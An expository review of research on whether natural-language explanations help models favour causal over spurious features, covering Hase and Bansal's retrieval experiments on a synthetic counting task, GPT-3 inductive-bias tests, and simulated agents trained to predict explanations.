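# Can natural-language explanations teach a model which features are causal?

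## Causal features, spurious features and what an explanation could add

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a model to examples that people have labelled, so that the model can label new inputs. A label gives the right answer but not the reason for it. If an incidental property of the inputs happens to accompany one of the labels, a model can get every training example right by relying on that property, and then go wrong on inputs where the two don't occur together. Researchers have long tried to supply the reason by pairing examples with short texts that explain their labels. In *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) describe the hope that these explanations will push a model towards relevant features and keep it from fitting to coincidences.

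In an invented example of the difficulty, someone has four customer reviews and wants to train a classifier that labels praise 1 and complaints 0.

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| The soup was wonderful! | 1 |
| A warm and funny film! | 1 |
| The plot dragged for two hours. | 0 |
| Our waiter was rude. | 0 |

Both favourable reviews end with an exclamation mark and both complaints end with a full stop. At least four rules therefore fit the data perfectly, and their predictions differ only on reviews that break the pattern.

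| Rule: answer 1 when ... | "The soup was wonderful." | "Our waiter was rude!" |
|---|---|---|
| the writer approves | 1 | 0 |
| the review ends with an exclamation mark | 0 | 1 |
| both conditions hold | 0 | 0 |
| either condition holds | 1 | 1 |

Sentiment is the causal feature in this task because it determines the label, so it still predicts the label when other correlations change. Punctuation is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Some papers call a causal feature "strong" and a spurious feature "weak" or a "shortcut". Sentiment is causal here only because the person who set the task decided to label praise as 1. If that person had wanted to detect exclamation marks, punctuation would be the causal feature and sentiment the spurious one, and the same four examples would fit that task equally well.

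Training data are confounded when the causal and the spurious feature always agree, as they do in the first table. A deconfounded test consists of inputs on which the two features disagree, so the model's answers show which one it uses. The terms follow *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), a study of simulated agents. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the same idea. Let h₁ and h₂ be two functions that each read one feature off an input x and return 0 or 1. For every training example (x, y), y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), and for every test input x, h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). A model's h₁-accuracy is the share of test inputs on which its answer equals h₁(x). Since the two functions never agree on the test set, h₁-accuracy and h₂-accuracy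 add up to 1.

A score near one half can come from a model that leans towards neither feature, or from one that follows the "both" or "either" rule in the second table. These rules score exactly one half on a balanced test, and a model that follows one of them uses the spurious feature on every input.

### Why the labels cannot choose

A million more reviews in which praise and exclamation marks coincide would not help, because all four rules would still score perfectly. The model's behavior on the deconfounded test then depends on its inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to settle on some rules over others that fit equally well.

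Si and colleagues measured this bias in two versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains labelled examples and the model's parameters do not change. Each prompt contained 16 confounded examples, and they tested the models on 1,200 deconfounded inputs. On reviews, both versions generally answered by sentiment rather than by length, final punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". On natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to answer by shallow features such as word overlap between the two sentences, while the version with additional instruction training answered by whether the second sentence followed from the first. The labels fit both rules equally well in each case, so the difference must have come from the models.

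*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives evidence that newer, larger models still have this problem. It compares the Tülu 3 language models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same supervised fine-tuning data. The models had picked up incidental patterns from the data, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and dropping the usual introductory sentence before code when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model was the most consistently overfit, but all three had learned the patterns to a significant degree.

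Someone who already knows which feature is spurious can collect examples that break the correlation. If the labels contain no errors, a single review reading "The soup was wonderful." with label 1 would eliminate the punctuation rule. But such examples may be rare or take a lot of work to collect, and a one-sentence explanation looks like an easier substitute.

The main reason to think explanations might work comes from human learning. The experiments in *Schema Acquisition from One Example* indicate that people can learn a general plan from a single story. Lampinen and colleagues draw on psychological research in which explanations help people learn from ambiguous examples and identify the causes that will generalise. In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) taught a Sudoku technique to adults who had never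 played. Each participant worked through one explained puzzle and then 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every error. Among those who mastered the technique, half were consistently accurate by the third practice puzzle and 90% by the tenth. These participants also applied it to puzzles with different digits and positions.

However, only about a third of the participants mastered it, and most of the others ended up with a strategy that gave the right answer half the time. The experiment supports the claim that some people can generalise quickly from a few explained examples, but also that many do not. It does not isolate how much the explanations contributed, because everyone received them.

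### From an explanation to a rule

An explanation here is text that gives the reason an input has its label or an action is right. Hase and Bansal (2021) use essentially this definition in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*. Lampinen and colleagues also require the text to connect the situation and the behaviour to the structure of the task. A true statement such as "The oven is silver" explains nothing unless the colour matters to the task. A rationale is an explanation for a single example, given either as free text or as a set of marked words, such as "wonderful" in the first review.

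Hase and Bansal treat training as a search for the most probable parameters θ of a model, given inputs X and labels Y. Each setting of the parameters implements some rule. With an explanation e, the posterior probability of a setting is

p(θ | X, Y, e) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) p(θ | e), where p(θ | e) = I(e).

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the rule predicts the labels. The second, the prior, is the probability of the rule apart from the labels, and here it depends on the explanation. The interpretation, I, maps the explanation's text to its effect on what the model computes, and is either learned or fixed by people. In this form, the formula assumes that the explanation bears on the labels only through the choice of θ. On confounded data, all rules that fit have the same likelihood, so only the prior can separate them.

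As an illustration, take just two candidates for the review task, the sentiment rule C and the punctuation rule S, and give each a probability of 50% at the start. Both predict all four labels, so after training on the labels they still stand at 50/50. Now an annotator adds to the first review: "Label 1, because the writer loved the soup." Suppose that the learner's interpretation makes such a sentence nine times likelier under C than under S. Bayes' rule gives

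p(C | e) = (0.5 × 9) / (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.9.

The probability of the causal rule rises from 50% to 90%. If the same words from the annotator are interpreted in a way that makes them equally likely under both rules, as a string of noise would be, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

If one label in ten in a dataset is wrong, a single deconfounded review has a probability of 0.9 under the correct rule and 0.1 under the other, which is again a ratio of nine. So the explanation, when the learner interprets it as its author meant it, provides as much evidence as one such review. Even so, if the learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of punctuation, the same explanation, interpreted the same way, raises the probability of the sentiment rule to only about 8%.

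Si and colleagues tried to steer their models by adding a fixed sentence after each example in the prompt, naming the feature they wanted the model to use, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1". These sentences raised accuracy on the named feature in most settings, and for the instruction-trained model they sometimes helped more than replacing half the examples with deconfounded ones. They worked less well against a strong initial bias. Their effect also varied greatly with the kind of feature. On the inference task, sentences that named the genre of the text (government documents or fiction) raised the instruction-trained model's accuracy on genre from 28.7% to 76.4%. Sentences that named word overlap raised its accuracy on overlap only from 39.2% to 42.3%, and lowered the base model's from 69.5% to 50.0%. A person would find "all the words of one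 sentence appear in the other" no harder to grasp than "this is fiction", so the models evidently did not interpret the two sentences as a person would.

People also infer more from an explanation than its literal content. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that people can infer the causal structure of a situation from an explanation if they know how normal the cited cause is. Nam, Hughes and colleagues, in *Show and tell*, treat explanations as a third way of learning causal structure, alongside observation and intervention, and develop a normative model of it. Annotators write for readers who make such inferences. Hase and Bansal warn that assuming a model's interpretation matches one's own risks anthropomorphising the model. They raise this because naming the causal feature did not help in a counting task.

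### Explanations as targets, inputs and priors

The formula does not specify how the text is used in training. Hase and Bansal sort existing methods by whether the explanation is a target the model must predict, an input to the model, or a prior that constrains which model training produces.

The agents of Lampinen and colleagues had explanations as targets. Besides the outputs that chose its actions, each agent had an output that generated text, and training rewarded it for predicting the explanation that the environment supplied. The agent never received the explanation as an input and needed none at test time. For text classifiers, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, write the corresponding training loss as

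L = α L_task + (1 − α) L_LM,

where L_task penalises wrong labels, L_LM penalises departures from the human explanation, and α sets the balance (they used 0.5). The hope is that the two outputs share internal machinery. To predict "because the writer loved the soup", a model has to represent sentiment somewhere, and the part that produces the label can then draw on that representation. Nothing in the loss obliges it to. Hase and Bansal find it possibly concerning that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any effect on how it does the task.

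The sentences that Si and colleagues put in their prompts are explanations used as inputs. Hase and Bansal (2022), in a workshop version of their framework, list this kind of prompting among the input methods. The sentences are in the model's context when it answers, and it learned how to use them during training before the experiment.

A common way to use a rationale as a prior starts from marked words. Hartmann and Sonntag describe the procedure. An annotator gives each word i of the input a score aᵢ, usually 1 for words that matter and 0 for the rest. During training, a separate method estimates how much weight âᵢ the model currently gives to each word, and the loss gains a second term:

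L = L_CLS + Σᵢ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ).

L_CLS is the ordinary classification loss. In the first review the annotator would mark "wonderful" and leave the exclamation mark at 0, so a model that relied on the exclamation mark would be penalized even though its answers were right. People decide before training starts that marking a word means "give this word weight".

The roles overlap, as Hase and Bansal show with two toy regressions. In the first, a student fits y = θx plus noise, with a normal prior on θ. A teacher can produce any estimate of θ either by adding one suitably chosen data point, which is an extra target, or by shifting the student's prior. In the second, the slope that links y to x₁ is β₁₁ when a binary feature x₂ is 0 and β₁₁ + β₁₂ when it is 1. The predictions are the same whether x₂ is treated as a further input to a single function or as information that fixes a prior over the slope.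 Hase and Bansal present both as simplified cases and say that neural language models would need a more formal analysis. The choice of role still matters a good deal in practice, because it determines who interprets the explanation. People do this when the explanation consists of marked words used with a penalty, but when it is free text used as a target or an input, the model must have learned to interpret it.

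### When the explanation contains the answer

Many explanations leak the label, so a model can get the answer from the explanation and skip the task. Hase and colleagues measured this label leakage with a second language model, T5, which predicted the answer from the explanation alone. By this estimate, human explanations leak the label about 85% of the time in CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with explanations, and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, a set of inference problems with explanations. In one e-SNLI problem, the first sentence describes a blond child and the second describes the same child as having brown hair. The human explanation is that the child would not have brown hair if he or she was blond, which is enough to answer "contradiction" without reading either sentence.

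Leakage does the most damage when explanations serve as inputs. Hase and Bansal point out that if human explanations are available at test time, the benefit of human labelling can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. If they are available only in training, the model may learn to copy the answer from them without learning whether sentiment or punctuation is the causal feature. Hase and Bansal's method therefore never shows the model an example's own explanation when it predicts that example's label. Leakage also affects how explanations are evaluated. *RORA* (2024) shows that existing measures reward a rationale for merely restating the label, and proposes a measure designed to be insensitive to leaked words.

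An explanation that leaks the label can still be a good one, as Hase and colleagues point out. For example, "label 1, because the writer loved the soup" gives away the label completely, but it also names exactly the right feature. However, when explanations leak the label, a higher score is not good evidence of a better rule.

### Features that a model should not ignore

Unlike the spurious features discussed so far, many features that researchers call spurious are ones a model cannot ignore without loss. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are necessary but insufficient. Punctuation in a review is irrelevant, and so is the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant". Negation can be necessary but insufficient. Suppose a text states that a price difference compounds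 to a hefty sum over time, and the task is to judge the claim "The differential will not grow". The right answer is "contradiction", and it depends on the word "not". But "not" does not make a claim a contradiction by itself, so a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears is relying on a spurious correlation.

Joshi and colleagues define the difference using two counterfactual probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. The further a feature's sufficiency is below 1, the more spurious they consider it. Irrelevant features are low in both necessity and sufficiency, while negation is high in necessity and low in sufficiency. These probabilities are averages over contexts,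 and exceptions are easy to find. For example, a film's title normally doesn't affect sentiment, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

Their experiments support this distinction. They removed information about particular features from the internal representations of RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model. Removing information about a double exclamation mark, which they had planted in the data as an irrelevant feature, barely changed accuracy on the inference task. When they removed information about word overlap, a necessary feature, accuracy fell sharply on the examples they tracked, the minority group for which the correlation is misleading. A toy example shows why. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds: the first two symbols of a sequence are identical, or the symbol 2 appears somewhere in it. If 2 appears in half of all sequences, independently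 of the rest, a model that ignores it can do no better than guess.

"Ignore this feature" is therefore a sound explanation for exclamation marks but a harmful one for negation. An explanation of a necessary feature has to convey how the feature combines with its context, for example that "not" reverses the meaning of the adjective after it, which is harder to interpret than the name of a feature.

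Deconfounding a test also makes its results harder to interpret. To build examples with heavy word overlap and a different label, a researcher has to change something else in the sentence, and the model may fail because of that change. RoBERTa-large correctly labeled 56.2% of such examples in HANS, a challenge set with many passives and adverbs such as "probably", and 93.6% of comparable examples from the dataset it had trained on. Much of the failure on HANS may be due to unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

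## A counting task in which naming the causal feature did not help

With real text, it is hard to tell what an explanation added, because a pretrained model may already have the information in the explanation or may learn it from the labels. Hase and Bansal therefore built an artificial task in which they controlled what the inputs, labels and explanations each contained. The model has to compare how often two integers occur in a sequence, and the two integers differ from sequence to sequence.

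Each input is a sequence of 20 integers. The first, the index, stands for a particular set of four integers, m, n, r and d. The second, the indicator, is either 1 or 2. When the indicator is 1, the label is 1 if the sequence contains more m's than n's and 0 if it contains fewer. When the indicator is 2, the same rule applies to r and d. The explanation is the list (index, m, n, r, d). Hase and Bansal give an example input that starts with 962 and 1. Its other 18 integers are two 80s, one 40, seven 17s, two 27s and six numbers that don't matter, such as 34 and 99.

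Its explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). The indicator is 1, so the pair to compare is 80 and 40. There are two 80s and one 40, so the label is 1. The seven 17s and two 27s would matter only if the indicator were 2. In words, the explanation means roughly "label 1, because there are more 80s than 40s, and the 17s and 27s don't matter here". But no one could recover that sentence from the five numbers alone without knowing what each position stands for and how the indicator determines which pair to compare.

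The causal feature of this sequence is whether 80s outnumber 40s, and the spurious feature is whether 17s outnumber 27s. Both features give the answer 1, so this example doesn't show which one determines the label. They are equally hard to compute, so a preference for easy features can't explain a model's choice between them. The roles also swap when the indicator changes, so the pair that is spurious in one sequence is causal in another with the same index. A model could ignore punctuation in the movie and restaurant reviews because it was always spurious, but a model that ignored 17s and 27s would fail half of this task.

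The training set has 5,000 sequences, ten for each of 500 index values. Sequences with the same index share an explanation, and the two values of the indicator are balanced among them. The four integers that matter lie between 1 and 100, and random integers from the same range fill any remaining slots. Half of the labels are 1. In the standard version of the data, the spurious pair agrees with the causal pair exactly half the time. The test set has 50,000 new sequences with the same 500 index values.

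A model can solve the task without explanations if it memorises which four integers belong to each index and learns how the indicator selects a pair. Given an explanation, it only has to learn the selection and the counting. Hase and Bansal compare this to answering ordinary questions. Someone who asks how many hours it takes to get from Addis Ababa to Dessie has not said that they mean by car, or that the road is 400 km long. An explanation that adds both facts and an average speed of 50 km/h leads to the answer of 8 hours. The index corresponds to the topic of the question, and the indicator to what the person asks about it.

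### Why the explanations are inputs

Hase and Bansal argue that explanations are most promising as inputs, partly because of the results of earlier attempts. Several groups had trained models to predict free-text explanations along with labels, but none had found that this improved task performance. Free-text explanations had shown promise as priors in computer vision, but Hase and Bansal knew of only one success on language tasks, which reduced each explanation to an unordered collection of words. The other successes they knew of in 2022 all used explanations as inputs. One method gave the model the same fixed list of explanations with every example, and another retrieved explanations from the training set. The third, studied by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), prompted a 280-billion-parameter model with examples that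 included explanations.

They also give two reasons that do not depend on this record. The first is that a model can reason directly with a relevant fact it reads. The second is that large language models such as GPT-3 already change their behavior when a prompt describes a task, so input text is a natural way to specify the task. The second reason is weaker for the experiments that follow, because the model Hase and Bansal trained was much less capable than GPT-3 and had no comparable ability to follow a prompt.

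A model that uses explanations as inputs must get them from somewhere at test time. Asking people to explain every new input is expensive, and their explanations may leak the label. Hase and Bansal instead use retrieval, searching the training set for explanations of other examples that might be relevant to the new one. They prefer this to a fixed list because a list becomes unwieldy as the number of explanations grows.

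The system has two parts. A retriever turns the input x and each stored explanation e into vectors, f(x) and f(e), and gives an explanation more weight the better the vectors match:

p(e | x) ∝ exp(f(e) · f(x)).

A classifier then reads the input together with an explanation and estimates the probability of each label y. The final prediction is the average of these estimates, weighted by the retriever's probabilities:

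p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) p(e | x),

where the sum runs over the explanations that the retriever ranks highest. As an invented illustration, suppose that the retriever gives a probability of 0.9 to an explanation with the right index and 0.1 to one with the wrong index. With the first, the classifier puts the probability of label 1 at 0.98, and with the second it can only guess, at 0.5. The prediction is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932. If the label is indeed 1, shifting more weight to the first explanation would improve the prediction, so training on labels alone can teach the retriever which explanations are useful.

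The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the 2019 language model that Joshi and colleagues used. Hase and Bansal's main set-up, TextCat, joined several explanations to the end of the input, with a special separator between the pieces, and the model read the whole string at once. In the usual setting, the classifier made six predictions per input, each with a different group of six explanations. An alternative, H-Mean, ran the classifier on the input with one explanation at a time and averaged the resulting internal representations.

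Hase and Bansal guard against label leakage by withholding an example's own explanation. In this task, that loses no information, because nine other sequences have an identical explanation. The explanation wouldn't leak the label anyway, because (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) doesn't indicate which integers are more frequent in a particular sequence, so the model still has to count. When explanations improve accuracy on this task, the gain therefore can't come from copying the answer.

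### What the explanations added

Without explanations, RoBERTa-base reached about 62% accuracy on the standard task, where guessing would give 50%. With retrieved explanations, it reached more than 98%. A trained retriever did as well as one that Hase and Bansal set to always pick explanations with the right index. It did about 7 points better than a pretrained retriever they left unchanged.

The model reached 87.11% when trained on 50,000 labelled sequences without explanations, which was worse than when it was trained on 5,000 sequences with explanations. Those 5,000 sequences contained only 500 distinct explanations, each a short list of numbers. RoBERTa-large, the larger version of the model, did not close the gap, and at 500 index values it did worse than the smaller one.

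The benefit depended on how hard the missing information was to learn from the labels. When Hase and Bansal kept the training set at 5,000 sequences but used only two index values, each index had 2,500 sequences. The model could then learn what to count, and it did as well without explanations as when it was given the integers directly. As the number of index values rose, its accuracy without explanations fell quickly.

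Hase and Bansal also tested imperfect explanations, since people's explanations are often vague or incomplete. In one version, they randomly shifted every integer except the index up or down by as much as 2, so 80 might appear as 79 and 40 as 42. Averaging many such explanations would recover the true numbers. Accuracy was about 92%, even with the best possible retriever. In another version, they split each explanation into two parts, such as (80, 0, 17, 0) and (0, 40, 0, 27), which the model had to combine. TextCat again reached more than 98% with the best possible retriever, but scored 6 to 8 points lower when the retriever had to be trained. With a trained retriever, it also beat H-Mean by 4.58 points, perhaps because H-Mean never receives both halves at once.

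These results are strong evidence that a model can get useful information from explanations. RoBERTa-base learned to find the relevant explanation, combine it with others and use it to decide what to count. But the results don't yet show that an explanation can steer a model from a spurious feature to a causal one, because the explanation (962, 80, 40, 17, 27) lists both pairs without marking which one to count, and the indicator in the input selects between them.

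### The causal-feature test

To test steering directly, Hase and Bansal varied how often the causal and spurious pairs agreed in the training data and how much the explanation included. At a correlation of 0, the pairs agreed half the time, as in the standard task, while at a correlation of 1 they always agreed, so the training data were confounded. The explanation gave either all four integers or only the pair that determined the label, which is "80, 40" in the example. The researchers always used the best possible retriever, so a failure could not come from looking up the wrong explanation. The test data stayed the same throughout, with the two pairs agreeing on half of the sequences.

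| Explanation | Correlation 0 in training | Correlation 1 in training |
|---|---|---|
| All four integers | above 99% | about 75% |
| Causal pair only | about 75% | about 75% |

The model succeeded in only one of the four settings, where the explanation did not single out the causal feature. When the explanation did single it out, the model failed whether or not the training data were confounded.

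Hase and Bansal suggest that a model scoring 75% most likely answered 1 whenever either pair favoured that answer, in other words whenever there were more m's than n's or more r's than d's. On the half of the test set where the pairs agree, this rule is always right. On the other half, exactly one pair favours 1, so the rule always answers 1, which is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore

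0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

However, other rules give the same score. Suppose a model always compares m with n and ignores the indicator. It is right whenever the pairs agree. When they disagree, it is right only if the indicator is 1, so it also gets half of those sequences right. The paper works out the score only for the either-pair rule; the other rows below use the same arithmetic for other rules.

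| Rule | Pairs agree | Pairs disagree, indicator 1 | Pairs disagree, indicator 2 | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 if either pair favours it | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Answer 1 only if both pairs favour it | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Always compare m with n | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Always compare r with d | 100% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Compare the causal pair | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
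| Compare the spurious pair | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Exchanging the 17s and 27s in the original example gives a sequence with two 17s and seven 27s. The label is still 1 with indicator 1, because 80s outnumber 40s, but it is now 0 with indicator 2, because 27s outnumber 17s. The either-pair rule and a model that always compares m with n both answer 1 in each case, so they make the same mistake with indicator 2 even though they use different features.

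More generally, a rule that ignores which pair is causal can score at most 75%. When the pairs disagree, the label depends on the indicator, whose two values are equally common, so such a rule is right half the time. A model could also reach 75% in other ways, such as by usually choosing the right pair but often miscounting. Overall accuracy can't tell these possibilities apart, but sorting the errors by indicator would show whether the model always used the same pair, and sorting them by label would distinguish the "either" rule from the "both" rule.

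The either-pair rule is also a slightly odd fit for the settings where the explanation gave only the causal pair. To apply the rule there, the model would also need the other two integers, which the explanation no longer contained. It might have memorised them for each index, or guessed them from the integers that occur often in the sequence. Hase and Bansal think that RoBERTa-base guesses this way when it has no index to go by. But that is a roundabout method when the two integers it needs are at the end of the input.

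### Why the pair did not work

The failures at a correlation of 1 and the failure at a correlation of 0 need different explanations. At a correlation of 1, the pairs agree on every training sequence, so every rule in the table fits the labels perfectly, including the one that compares the spurious pair. When the explanation lists all four integers, the model can use them to find both features, but it can fit every training example without using the indicator. It would have to know beforehand that indicator 1 refers to the first pair, and it could not have learned this in earlier training because Hase and Bansal had just invented the convention. Experiments in the paper's appendix fit this view. With all four integers, the model kept performing well as the correlation rose, as long as it stayed below 1. Evidently, the model could learn what the indicator does from a limited number of sequences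 on which the pairs disagreed.

The result for the causal pair at a correlation of 0 is more puzzling. The rule "compare the two integers at the end" fits every training label, while the either-pair rule fits only about three quarters of them, by the same arithmetic as on the test set. So the labels fit the right interpretation of the explanation better than the alternatives, but the model still didn't learn it from 5,000 examples.

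Hase and Bansal suggest how this could happen. A person would read the "80, 40" added to the sequence as an instruction to count those two integers, but the model receives a string of numbers, a separator and two more numbers. Only the separator distinguishes the explanation from the rest of the sequence. The addition also doesn't affect the comparison the model has to make, because it raises both counts by one, from two 80s and one 40 to three 80s and two 40s. This failure led Hase and Bansal to warn against anthropomorphising the model. In the 2022 version of the paper, they repeat the warning among the risks of the method and add that better performance with explanations doesn't show that a model will behave exactly as a person would.

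The general warning is sound, but the specific account is a conjecture, because Hase and Bansal did not test it by changing how the causal pair appears, for instance by placing it next to a symbol that never occurs in a sequence. The account also applies equally well to the explanation that worked. Adding 80, 40, 17 and 27 raises all four counts by one and leaves both comparisons unchanged, yet the model learned to use that explanation almost perfectly. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that this success may be more impressive than the failure is surprising. Unlike the shorter explanation, the longer one starts with the index, which repeats the first number of the sequence and is usually far larger than the integers to be counted. That could make the explanation easier to recognise, but the experiments do not separate the effect of the index from the effect of listing four integers.

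In another experiment in the appendix, Hase and Bansal added 5 to each integer in the full explanation, so that 80, 40, 17 and 27 became 85, 45, 22 and 32. The explanation was still just as informative to a reader who knew to subtract 5. The model struggled to interpret these explanations with little training data, but learned to with more. This shows that a change of format that removes no information can make an explanation useless to a model until it has learned from examples how to interpret it. It suggests that the causal pair might also have worked with more data, but this remains a guess because the experiment used the full explanation.

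In the earlier formula, the explanation can shift probability towards the causal rule only through the interpretation I. Here the explanation had the right content, and a person who knew the format would have put nearly all the probability on that rule. In the confounded setting, the model still scored higher with the full explanation than with none. Hase and Bansal conclude that the explanation helped the model use the two features at all, but did not help it choose between them.

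### Six conditions

From all these experiments, Hase and Bansal draw six conditions for explanations to help. The first must hold for explanations to be useful in principle, and the other five for retrieval to work in practice.

1. *The explanation improves on what the model can infer from the input alone.* This fails when there are only two index values, because the model then does just as well without explanations.
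2. *An easily computed feature links the input to the right explanations.* The index does this in the counting task. When Hase and Bansal removed it from the inputs, accuracy with a trained retriever fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. *Explanations of some examples are relevant to others.* In one experiment, every training sequence had its own index and the test sequences had new ones, so no stored explanation was exactly right. Retrieval still added 7.6 points when similar index values went with similar integers, but only 4.3 points when the two were unrelated.
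4. *The classifier has an interpretation of the explanations that is already known or that it can identify from the training data.*
5. *The classifier is reasonably good before the retriever starts to learn.* When both began training together, training failed.
6. *The retriever is reasonably good before the classifier starts to learn.* Random noise in the retriever's parameters could make retrieval impossible to learn. So could starting from plain RoBERTa-base instead of a version trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

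The second, fifth and sixth conditions concern retrieval, so they don't apply when a person writes an explanation directly into the prompt. The first and fourth apply whenever a model reads an explanation, and the fourth is decisive for choosing between a causal and a spurious feature. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations break ties between such features only when the model can already interpret them.

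This is a problem for anyone who hopes that explanations will make up for confounded data. In the counting task, the model learned to interpret the full explanation from sequences on which the two pairs disagreed, which confounded data lack. When such sequences are available, they already provide evidence about which feature is causal, although the explanation may still greatly reduce the amount of data needed, as it did here. Without them, the model must have learned to interpret the explanation elsewhere. Hase and Bansal expect large language models to learn this during pretraining, and point to GPT-3's ability to carry out tasks that a prompt describes.

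In the setting with the causal pair and a correlation of 0, the labels were enough in principle to identify the right interpretation, because the wrong ones made errors. So "identify" in the fourth condition has to mean that a particular model can find the interpretation with the data and training method at hand. The experiment with the added 5 supports this reading, since the same kind of explanation failed with little data and worked with more. But this reading also makes the condition hard to check in advance. Someone who sees a model fail can say that the interpretation was not identifiable, but would need a separate test to show it.

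Hase and Bansal present the conditions as a position based on their results. When they found no significant benefit from retrieving explanations on three human-written datasets, they inferred that at least one condition had not been met, but they could not tell which. They call for a diagnostic procedure to narrow it down.

### How far the result carries

Each failed result in the causal-feature test probably comes from a single training run. Hase and Bansal repeated training with different random seeds only in a few representative settings and applied the resulting margins of error to the rest. The gap between 75% and 99% is far larger than those margins. But sometimes a model either learns a rule or misses it completely, and a margin measured in one setting doesn't reliably indicate how often that happens in another. Several runs with the causal pair would show whether the model always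 misses the right interpretation or only sometimes.

The explanations were also lists of integers. This made the experiment well controlled, because RoBERTa-base could not have seen the lists before and had to learn their meaning from the training data. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about explanations in ordinary sentences. Unlike "80, 40", "Count the 80s and the 40s" contains a verb and a grammatical structure that a language model has seen many times. The result shows that a model can fail to use an explanation that contains all the necessary information, but it doesn't show how often this will happen with real explanations.

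Finally, RoBERTa-base is small by current standards and was not trained to follow instructions. In later experiments by Si and colleagues, sentences naming a feature often steered GPT-3 towards it, though unevenly. Hase and Bansal predicted two opposing trends as language models improve. Models will store more knowledge, so explanations will more often repeat what they have already learned, but they will also become better at interpreting explanations, which should make the remaining ones more valuable. The second trend matters more for choosing between features, because even complete knowledge of a topic wouldn't show a model which of two correlated features its trainers had in mind.

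Factors other than size and pretraining could also matter. Later in 2021, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues got the opposite result with simulated agents trained to predict explanations.

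## Agents that learned to use the feature their explanations named

Lampinen and colleagues trained agents in simulated rooms by reinforcement learning, in which an agent comes to favour actions that have earned rewards. The task, taken from cognitive science, was to find the odd one out. In the basic version, each room contained four objects, one of which was unique along a single dimension, for example because it was the only green one. The agent got a reward of 1 for choosing that object and 0 for choosing another, so guessing succeeded a quarter of the time.

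In the 2D version, the agent moves around a 9 by 9 grid and chooses an object by walking onto it. Objects vary in colour, shape, texture and kind of position, such as in a corner or against a wall. In each room, the values of the attributes that don't matter come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. An agent that has looked at only three objects could therefore think that one is unique in shape and another in colour, and would have to look at the fourth to find out which object is unique. The 3D version replaces shape with size and gives the agent a first-person view, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

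The environment generated two kinds of explanation. When the agent came close to an object, a property explanation described it, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose an object, a reward explanation gave the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the choice was wrong, this explanation listed the features the object shared with others.

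In the main experiments, these texts were only targets. The agent's visual network turned each image into a vector, and a memory network combined the vector with what the agent had seen before. Several output layers, or heads, then used the result. One chose the action, one estimated future reward, one reconstructed the image and one predicted the explanation word by word. With the weights for the main 2D tasks, the training loss was

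L = L_action + 0.5 L_value + L_image + 0.033 L_text − 0.01 H.

L_text penalises the agent for giving the correct words a low probability, and H, the entropy of the agent's choice of action, encourages it to keep trying different actions. The predicted text does not feed into the action head, so learning to predict it can affect the agent's choices only through the visual and memory networks that the heads share.

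In 2D, agents with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents without them. In 3D, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%. The 2D agents without explanations solved the rooms where position mattered and some of those where colour did, but learned little about shape and texture. When Lampinen and colleagues used only rooms where shape or texture mattered, agents without explanations made some progress on both, so the easier features had apparently kept the earlier agents from learning the harder ones.

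### Three features that always agree

In these rooms, the rewards are enough to show which dimension matters. Lampinen and colleagues removed this information in a further 2D experiment with perfectly confounded training data. The correct object was now unique in colour, shape and texture at once, and the other three objects matched one another in all three. All four objects had the same kind of position. At test, a different object was unique along each dimension, and the fourth had no unique feature. An invented example:

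| Object | Training room | Test room |
|---|---|---|
| A | green striped triangle (correct) | green solid square |
| B | purple solid square | purple solid triangle |
| C | purple solid square | purple striped square |
| D | purple solid square | purple solid square |

Four groups of agents trained with the same rewards. One group had no explanations, and the other three had explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. In a room like this one, an agent in the shape group would learn to predict that object A was a triangle and that choosing it was correct because it was the only triangle.

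| Dimension | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents with explanations of that dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, which was easier for them to learn than shape or texture. With explanations, they followed whichever dimension the text named. Nothing in the environment made shape the causal feature rather than colour, so the explanations alone determined which one counted as causal. Because the agents followed the explanations for each dimension, the explanations weren't simply helping them find a naturally better feature. The texture result is the most impressive because the explanations overcame a strong bias towards other features, whereas explanations about colour only had to strengthen an existing preference.

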